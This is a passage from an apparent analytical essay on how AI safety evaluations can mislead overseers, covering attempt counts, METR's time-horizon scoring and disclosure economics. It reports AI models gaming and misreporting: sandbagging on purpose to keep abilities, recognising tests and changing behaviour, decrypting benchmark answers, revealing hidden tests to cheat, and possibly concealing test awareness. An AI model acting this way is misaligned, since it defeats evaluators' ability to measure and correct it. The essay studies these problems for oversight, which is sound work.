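If the hypothetical model solves 26 tasks without cheating, it is over the limit, and the regulator doesn't need to know how many more it could have solved. A score below the limit is less conclusive, because one more change to how the model was tested might have raised the score above it.

In the example, the model "never" solves 68 of the tasks, but the test shows only that it didn't solve them in the attempts it had. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose *p* is one in a thousand for each task. With ten attempts at each, the model would probably solve at most one of the 68. With a thousand attempts at each, it would solve about 43.

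Testers could stop when extra effort no longer raises the score. Such a plateau is useful evidence, but only about the kind of effort they increased. On the corrected memory corruption tests, GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's prompt scored 0.32 after both 10 and 20 attempts. It seemed to have reached its limit, yet it scored 0.55 with Naptime's tools. When Glazunov and Brand doubled Gemini 1.5 Pro's attempts from 20 to 40 on the original version of the tests, its score rose from 0.60 to 0.68. When they instead kept 20 attempts and doubled the number of steps, it rose to 0.76. They did not search extensively for the best settings, because raising the benchmark score wasn't their main goal.

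Nobody can try every combination. Varying six things, with only five options for each, gives 15,625 set-ups, not counting repeat runs. People also invent new tools and prompts after a model's release. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00 because people outside Meta came up with a better way to use it.

Even a huge search can miss what another team finds. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 A100 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers knew things about the safeguards that real attackers wouldn't, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But it suggests that an overseer shouldn't judge a testing effort only by how much compute it used.

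The test has no natural stopping point, so the overseer has to choose one and can reasonably base it on the attacker's resources. If the regulator is worried about a small criminal group with $10,000 and a month to spend, the testers should use at least that much money and time and the tools such a group could get. If the model's weights are public, they should also try training it further, because the group could do the same. A hostile government could spend far more, so a log that is sufficient evidence for the criminal threat might not be sufficient for the government one.

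The regulator could instead keep a cheap test and add a safety margin, for example by lowering the limit from 25 tasks to 15. But the size of the margin is hard to choose. On the buffer overflow tests, Naptime added almost nothing to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score but raised GPT-4 Turbo's to 20 times the published figure. Any fixed margin would have been too large for one model or too small for the other.

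The regulator can learn more from reading the failed attempts than from the score. Stein-Perlman mentions models that gave up too early or put the answer in the wrong format, problems a user could fix. If 20 of the hypothetical model's 79 failures ended in one of these ways, the regulator has good reason to ask for another run. If the model spent hours on each task, used its tools correctly and misunderstood the flaw, more effort is less likely to help. The regulator can also compare the test with the product. If a developer sells its model with a debugger and a team of sub-agents, it would have trouble justifying a safety test without them.

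A full signed log makes these checks possible. An independent team could start from the settings it records and try to raise the score. If specialists with enough time and access fail, the regulator has better evidence that the developer tried hard than the developer's word.

### Models that recognise tests

All of this assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. But it may recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, it could deliberately underperform on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or appear safer and more cooperative than it really is.

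In an older example from the car industry, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected the official laboratory test and fully turned on the emissions controls only during it. The instruments measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars produced far more nitrogen oxides on the road.

An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote for that purpose. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared an early and a late copy of a model from one long training run. The rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between them. In March 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reasoning about being tested had increased in OpenAI's o3 and newer models during training focused on abilities, across many environments.

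Researchers usually measure this awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. In one case, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that its scenario was probably fictional. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

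Apollo Research also found direct evidence of sandbagging in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having abilities removed, because it needed them for a long-term goal. The goals that testers put in the model's instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. The result therefore shows that a model can underperform on purpose when it has a reason to, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests that give it no such goal.

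More attempts don't solve this problem. In the ten-attempts example, the model failed some tasks by chance, so trying again helped. A model that fails a task deliberately may fail it ten times out of ten. If it doesn't write down why, the transcripts may look like those of a model that can't do the task.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model was supposed to find obscure information on the web, but instead recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers. The outputs were real, but in those cases the score didn't measure how well the model searches.

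### Does recognising a test change the result?

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI addressed evaluation awareness in *How we measure alignment* (2026), a statement on its methods. According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect instead of behaving as they do in daily use. OpenAI therefore also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour.

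Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied did worse in OpenAI's own evaluations than in similar decisions in real use. The evaluations they studied were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. The result is the opposite of the obvious worry, which is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

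The gaps seem to have depended on what the models thought the test was for. They were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. In a further experiment, telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. An overseer therefore can't assume that every model that recognises a test is hiding something, because a model may misunderstand the test's purpose and look less safe than it is.

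A smaller experiment a week later, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), gave a more worrying result. It used a honeypot, a test that gives a model an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

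The two findings are compatible. peralice's added line revealed roughly what the test measured, as well as the fact that it was a test, and Hsu and Arnesen had found that information about the objective changes behaviour. But the experiment used only one environment, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, called it "very tentative". In a separate programming task that wasn't a honeypot, Fable 5.2 did cheat. If the pattern holds, a good score on an obvious honeypot would be poor evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

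Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity as well as in what they write. For each transcript in an automated audit, an investigator examined that activity, and a judge scored how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

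cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader knows that it influenced a choice in 43% of the transcripts, but not whether the model then acted more safely or less safely, or by how much. In an earlier case, evaluation awareness prevented a conclusion altogether. According to Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, it was so strong in Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research gave it as a reason why it couldn't properly assess the model's alignment.

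### Why did GPT-5.6 Sol mention tests less often?

Apollo Research had early access to GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it stated awareness of being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This could be good news, because a model that doesn't recognise a test can't adapt its behaviour to it. But Sol might recognise tests as often as GPT-5.5 did and reveal it less in its written reasoning, so Apollo cautioned that the drop was not clearly an improvement.

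The news site Forkast concluded that Sol had learned not to reveal its awareness of being tested. It noted that when Apollo compared the two models at the same reasoning effort, Sol reasoned about its grading criteria more often than GPT-5.5. This is evidence against the idea that Sol pays less attention to tests, but it doesn't establish that the model hides anything. A model can think about how someone will grade its work without concluding that it is in a safety test. The comparison also shows that reasoning effort matters. A model that writes less has fewer opportunities to mention a test, so part of the drop in mentions could come from the effort settings.

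Other observations suggest that Sol was still recognising tests. METR (2026) saw substantial situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and reasoning about the evaluation environment. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, Sol's reasoning included a wrong guess about the test's purpose, so it could not have adapted its behaviour to the real one.

Six days after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh it together with the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. METR goes further and says a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could make it more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks traditional pre-release tests can't check whether this has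 happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

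## How can the same genuine results support different conclusions?

Suppose the hypothetical developer reported its only run in full, and the model performed as well as it could on all 100 cyberattack tasks. A reviewer reads the transcripts and finds 27 correct answers, six of which the model copied from a file an engineer forgot to delete. If the reviewer counts those six tasks as failures, the model solved 21 tasks and passes. If the reviewer counts them as successes, it solved 27 and the developer must add safeguards. If the reviewer excludes them, it solved 21 of 94, or about 22%.

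The signed log is the same in all three cases, and the regulator's limit of 25 tasks doesn't specify which count to use. One could argue for 27 because real attackers also look for secrets in forgotten files, or for 21 because a victim's computer rarely contains a file with the solution.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The evaluator METR had this problem on a larger scale in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it expects a model to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert needs. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish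 the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

The model attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, independently, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a human takes to do a task and *h* is the horizon, the predicted chance of success is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

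The method works well if the model solves most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. With a stronger model, the 50% point moves towards the end of the range of tasks or beyond it, and a few results on the longest tasks can shift it a long way. As an illustration, take a β of 0.6 and vary how often the model solves 16-hour tasks:

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
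| 45% | 11 hours |
| 70% | 66 hours |
| 85% | 288 hours |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Having few tasks was also a problem earlier. The post *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's original set had only 14 tasks in that range. METR has since enlarged the set.

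The analysis can also change a horizon after the runs are over. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements, although nothing was wrong with the logs. The mistake was in regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following random noise too closely.

### One set of runs, three horizons

METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

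METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

In normal working time, the estimates range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks, and 11,400 hours is more than five years. The choice of how to count cheating also affects how Sol compares with its competitors. According to Transformer, METR's usual rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol is far ahead of Opus 4.6.

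Each treatment assumes something different about what Sol would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that it would have failed, but a model that can solve a task honestly may still take a shortcut. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them assumes that those runs would have gone like the rest. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about where the curve crosses 50%.

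The confidence interval reflects the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks and runs, but not from METR's choice of how to score them. Under the usual rule the interval ends at 40 hours, yet METR got 71 hours by discarding the same attempts. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, interval 5 to 40" would underestimate how uncertain the result was, even though the range was calculated properly.

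The horizon also depends on how well METR detects cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Any cheating they miss counts as success under all three treatments. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have narrowed the gap.

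### What METR relied on instead

METR, which needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings, did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It therefore did not think that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

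This conclusion doesn't depend on how anyone scores the cheating in METR's own tasks, so it is more robust than one drawn from the 11.3-hour figure alone. But the other scores came from the company under evaluation, and a model that cheats on METR's tests may cheat on other benchmarks. The long-term trend is also a reasonable guide to a typical new model, but not to one that departs from the trend, which is the case an overseer would most want to catch.

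A smaller version of the problem seems to have occurred with GPT-5.4, which METR added to its time-horizon page on April 10, 2026. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that the model's horizon was about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly 12 hours, would be ahead of GPT-5.4 under the first rule and slightly behind it under the second. The article is labelled AI-generated and relies on figures shared by an observer, so it is weaker evidence than METR's own account of Sol. It also wrongly describes the time horizon as how long a model can operate by itself. If its figures are right, the scoring rule changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of 2.3, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

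### Sixteen survey answers

METR published all three horizons for Sol, so readers could see how much the scoring rule mattered. Readers have a harder time when a company publishes one sentence about its results. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which might speed up technical progress dangerously, and concluded that the resulting risk of catastrophe was "very low".

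Anthropic's automated tests no longer gave that conclusion much support. Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another set it scored 0.613. If it had scored below 0.6, Anthropic would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. The survey asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that improvements to scaffolding (the software around the model) and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

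METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at "none". Five of the 16 first chose something other than the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no in its summary.

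Anthropic could have written that 11 of the 16 chose the lowest option at first, or that 15 had chosen it after the follow-up and one hadn't answered. Either sentence would have been accurate and less reassuring to readers than "none".

The follow-up resembles a developer rechecking only unwelcome test results. Some of the five may well have misunderstood the question, but so may some of the 11, and Anthropic didn't ask them. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It saw only summaries of the exchanges, but had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed these five strongly. It rated this a minor issue.

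METR considered the answer options a bigger problem. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "<50%", even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage. It also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, because its own trials had shown that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their work.

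The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling a higher safety level in or out. The table with the key question was about abilities a human researcher would have "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could make people understate what the model could do.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because its question was about replacing a researcher, and AI might speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the overall direction.

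### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR had run its own tests of the model, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that the model had automated a key field of research. With only the evidence in the Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed.

For each claim, METR separately rated whether Anthropic had provided enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It could therefore report that it agreed with the main conclusion despite finding significant problems with the reasoning. It remained uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

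The distinction matters when a company is deciding whether to release a new model, because that model doesn't yet have the months of public use that Opus 4.6 had after Anthropic released it. If an overseer accepted the survey because its conclusion turned out to be right, a developer could run the same survey on a stronger model, get the same "none", and be wrong. METR pointed out that its review did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. It would also be a mistake to treat a flaw in a developer's argument for safety as evidence that the model is dangerous.

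METR shared its criticisms with Anthropic and expected two revisions. Anthropic would clarify that one person had never directly answered, and it would describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest", since the survey had asked only about modest ones. Assuming these changes, METR wrote a second version of its review and withdrew the two objections they addressed. It still judged the evidence inadequate. The revisions would make the description of the survey accurate, but 15 answers of "<50%" don't establish that a risk is very low.

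In August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of a different risk, catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". Unless a company attaches numbers to these words, an overseer can't tell whether such a change means the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

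### OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats

Experiments with a control group also leave room for interpretation. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early and much-discussed example, tested whether people did better with GPT-4 than with the internet alone, an improvement called "uplift".

OpenAI recruited 50 students and 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. Expert graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

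| Average gain with GPT-4 (points) | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The study found no improvement in how innovative the answers were or how long they took. OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant. A difference is significant if the probability that chance alone would produce one at least that large is below a set threshold, usually 5%.

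With that limit, false alarms become more likely as researchers make more comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons. Even if GPT-4 had no effect, 50 independent tests with a 5% limit would produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 92%. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the limit for each is 0.1%.

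OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been statistically significant if the company had tested only that measure and made no correction. Critics therefore have a serious objection, because total accuracy is an obvious summary of whether the model helped, and a correction that guards against false alarms makes real effects easier to miss. In a safety test, missing a real danger can do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

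In OpenAI's defence, researchers shouldn't choose their main measure after seeing the results. With enough measures, one will usually look impressive by luck, just as the best of 27 runs usually does. If OpenAI had publicly named total accuracy as its only main test beforehand, it could have justifiably used the 5% limit. In one respect, OpenAI made an effect easier to find by using one-sided tests, which look only for improvement. It also wrote that the research version of GPT-4 may increase experts' access to information about biological threats, and did not claim that GPT-4 was harmless. OpenAI raised the point about missed dangers itself.

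Both sides have good arguments about the significance test, which is a reason not to let it settle the question. The size of the effect and the uncertainty around it are more informative than the label "significant".

### "No significant difference" is not "no difference"

An example shows how much a study of this size can miss. Suppose the experts' total accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 25 people in each half of the group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be 1.5 × √(2/25), or about 0.42. A gain of 0.88 would then be about two standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gain at least that large about 2% of the time, which meets the 5% limit but not the 0.1% limit.

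If GPT-4 truly raised accuracy by 0.88 points, a study like this would find a significant effect about 66% of the time with the 5% limit but only about 13% of the time with the 0.1% limit. The confidence interval matching the 0.1% limit would run from a loss of about 0.5 points to a gain of about 2.3. It includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also includes effects more than twice as large as the one OpenAI measured.

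OpenAI summarised the study by saying that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift". "At most" is stronger than the data support, because OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) emphasised the opposite possibility. "Could" and "maybe" are compatible with the results, but a reader who saw only that headline might not guess that the measured gain was less than one point out of ten.

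Statistical significance doesn't show whether a difference matters, either. With 5,000 people in each half, a gain of 0.1 points would pass even the stricter significance threshold but might make no practical difference to an attacker. OpenAI tried to assess practical importance by counting how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10. More participants reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences weren't significant either. OpenAI also admitted that nobody knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

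The study's design could have pushed the measured effect in either direction. GPT-4 writes long answers, so the gain in completeness may partly reflect how much people wrote down rather than how much they found out. On the other hand, it had no browsing or data-analysis tools, and the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around refusals. Participants also wrote plans but did no laboratory work.

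### Uplift evidence in 2026

Later studies have found larger effects on planning. In a trial that Anthropic included in its February 2026 report, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, while those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic gives the uplift as 2.53 times, which is below its threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards. But a score between 50% and 76% means an uplift of about 2 to 3 times, even if the internet group's score is exact, so the true uplift could be above or below the threshold.

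The same trial can also sound alarming or reassuring depending on which finding comes first. Opus 4 more than doubled people's scores, yet every participant made critical errors. Anthropic had already decided to apply the stronger safeguards to Opus 4, so an overseer didn't have to decide which interpretation was right. Anthropic also used these figures for Opus 4.6 because it had not repeated the trial with the newer model.

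Other work from 2026 points to a difference between knowledge and laboratory skill. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without them. In Anthropic's tests for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 with model access and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors considered none of the biologists' plans fully viable.

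Practical laboratory work has produced less certain results. Hong and colleagues, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 novices attempt tasks from a virology workflow in a real laboratory. Those with language models did about 1.4 times as well as those without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. "No significant uplift" correctly describes this result. But the study can't rule out a large uplift from the models people use now, because the interval runs from about a quarter less success to more than two and a half times as much, and the models in the trial were from mid-2025.

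## Can a sceptical overseer correct for what is left out?

The hypothetical regulator knows that the developer wants to release its model, so it could assume that anything missing from the submission would have hurt the developer's case. Developers who expected this might disclose everything. Economists worked out in the early 1980s when this reasoning succeeds, and later work found several ways it fails.

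### Apples in a box

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) asked whether a seller without competitors can mislead buyers by saying too little. One example is a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the exact number. The seller can stay silent or make a vague statement such as "at least three", but can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards.

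Suppose buyers at first assume that an unlabelled box holds an average number of apples, about 50. The market then changes step by step:

1. Sellers with more than 50 apples can get a better price by printing the number on the box, so they do.
2. Buyers notice that the boxes still without a label hold 50 apples or fewer, about 25 on average, and they lower their offers.
3. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now do better with a label, so they add one too.
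4. The average for unlabelled boxes falls to about 12, then to about 6, and so on, until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to label it.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it also works on vague statements. A box labelled "at least six" must hold exactly six apples, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

Grossman chose conditions in which a seller would be most tempted to mislead, with no competitors, no repeat customers and no word of mouth. Even then, the seller reveals the truth. Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that force sellers to disclose particular facts, and in the apple market a law against lying is enough.

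In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but can't misreport any. He called this a persuasion game and mentioned a regulated firm and its regulator as another example.

The proof compares two estimates of the product's quality: the one buyers would make if they saw all the data, and the one they make from the salesman's report. The salesman could always show everything, so he conceals data only if the second estimate is at least as high as the first. But because rational buyers are right on average, both estimates must average the product's true average quality over all the data the salesman might have. If the second were sometimes higher and never lower, its average would be too high. The two estimates must therefore be equal in every case, so the salesman gains nothing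 by concealing data that matter to the buyer.

### What the argument takes for granted

This argument has several premises, and authentication supplies only the first, which is that developers cannot lie. If the others also held for AI evaluations, authentication through signatures and proofs would almost be enough by itself, because the overseer's suspicion would make developers disclose what they had left out.

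| Premise | In the apple market | Does authentication supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller can't lie, and checking costs almost nothing | The buyer counts the apples | Largely, for statements about what happened in a run |
| Buyers know what evidence the seller has | They know that the seller knows the number | No; an unreported run may leave no trace |
| The seller knows the truth | The seller knows the number | No; a developer may have only an uncertain score |
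| Everyone agrees on what counts as good news | More apples are better | No; a high hacking score may please customers and alarm a regulator |
| Buyers assume the worst and act on it | They pay only for the number on the label | No; this depends on the overseer's habits and powers |

Even the first premise holds only for precise statements. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. The claim is easy to make but hard for patients to check, partly because nobody has defined "best". A signed statement that a model is "low risk" has the same problem.

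Milgrom was open about the second premise, under which buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A signature on a log can't confirm that nothing was left out. Milgrom suggested treating the number of pieces of data as random and unverifiable instead, but did not explore the idea.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

A few years later, Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold some information, such as earnings forecasts, even though releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. One of Dye's explanations is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like a manager with no news.

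Many developers can withhold low scores even when the overseer is sceptical. Suppose that a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, that higher is safer and that every score is equally likely. Half of all developers have run the test. The other half haven't, and they can't prove it. If the overseer treats silence as a score of 41, developers with higher scores show them and those with lower scores don't. The silent group then consists of the untested developers, whose models would score 50 on average, and the tested ones with scores below 41, who average about 21. The untested developers outnumber the tested ones in this group, so its overall average is about 41, as the overseer assumed. Neither the overseer nor the developers have a reason to change what they do, so the scores below 41 stay hidden.

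If *q* is the share of developers who haven't run the test, the cut-off is 100 × √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

| Share of developers without a result | Lowest score that developers show |
|---|---|
| 50% | 41 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 0% | 0 |

Even if only 1% of developers have no result, those with the worst 9% of scores can keep them hidden, because an overseer can't be sure that a developer who reports nothing has a result.

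The overseer in this example is right on average, but it assigns a score of 41 both to a developer that hid a score of 5 and to one that never ran the test and might have scored 90. More suspicion wouldn't help it tell them apart. If it treated silence as a zero, every developer that ran the test would disclose its score, but the overseer would also treat every untested model as the worst possible.

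Knowing which tests took place helps an overseer. Dye's later paper, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studies investors who sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the cut-off for disclosure and the more firms disclose. An overseer could therefore improve disclosure without seeing any additional scores, for example through preregistration, which would reveal that a test was planned.

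### What is one signed pass worth?

The same problem affects evidence that a developer does show. Suppose safe models pass a test 90% of the time and unsafe ones pass it 20% of the time, and the overseer initially thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe models, 90 safe and 20 unsafe ones would pass, so one pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 90/110, or about 82%.

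Now suppose each developer runs the test five times and shows one pass if it has any. Almost all of the 100 safe models will pass at least once. An unsafe model fails all five runs with probability 0.8^5, or about 33%, so about 67 of the 100 unsafe models will also pass at least once. The same signed pass now raises the probability of safety only to 100/167, or about 60%.

| Runs from which the developer picks one pass | Probability that the model is safe |
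|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 10 | 53% |

These figures assume that the runs are independent. If an unsafe model either always passes or always fails, repeating the test doesn't make it more likely to pass, and a pass still means an 82% probability that the model is safe.

An overseer who knows about the five runs can make this correction with a pocket calculator. But the correction doesn't recover the missing information. If the overseer saw all five results, its estimate could be very different:

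| Passes in all five runs | Probability that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 4 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

The 60% estimate averages these possibilities. If the overseer required 75% confidence, it would reject both a developer with five passes out of five and one with a single lucky pass.

A developer with five passes would normally want to show them all, but overseers may not have time to look at them. Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the best items, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one shown. If an overseer can look at only one result and it is a pass, the overseer can't tell from this assumption whether the other four passed or failed. If the overseer had time for all five and knew they existed, but was shown only one pass, the overseer would conclude that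 the other four had failed and put the probability of safety at 0.1%.

In practice, the overseer may not know whether a developer ran the test once or five times. Suppose half the developers run it once and half run it five times, and all of them show every pass and hide every failure. Out of 200 safe and 200 unsafe models, about 90 safe and 61 unsafe ones would then be reported with exactly one pass. Nearly all of the safe ones come from developers that ran a single test. Of the unsafe ones, 20 come from single runs and 41 from developers that hid four failures. The overseer would again give every model with one reported pass about a 60% chance of being safe. If it knew the number of runs, it would give 82% to the models tested once and 0.1% to those whose developers hid four failures.

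### The prosecutor and the judge

Requiring developers to report every run would remove all these problems, but *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes another that would remain. In the paper's best-known example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, and must report the full result. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and why the prosecutor chose it.

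Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone, because innocence is more likely than guilt. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones.

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. An investigation points to all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, so each defendant it points to has a 50% chance of being guilty. We assume that this is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

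The judge gains nothing from this information. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is again 70 correct decisions.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the prosecutor withhold the result wouldn't change the outcome, as long as the judge knew which investigation had taken place and could verify whatever the prosecutor reported. They also show that no other way of communicating would help the prosecutor more. A rational judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of those convicted are guilty, and 30 guilty defendants can't produce more than 60 convictions.

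### Letting developers design their own tests

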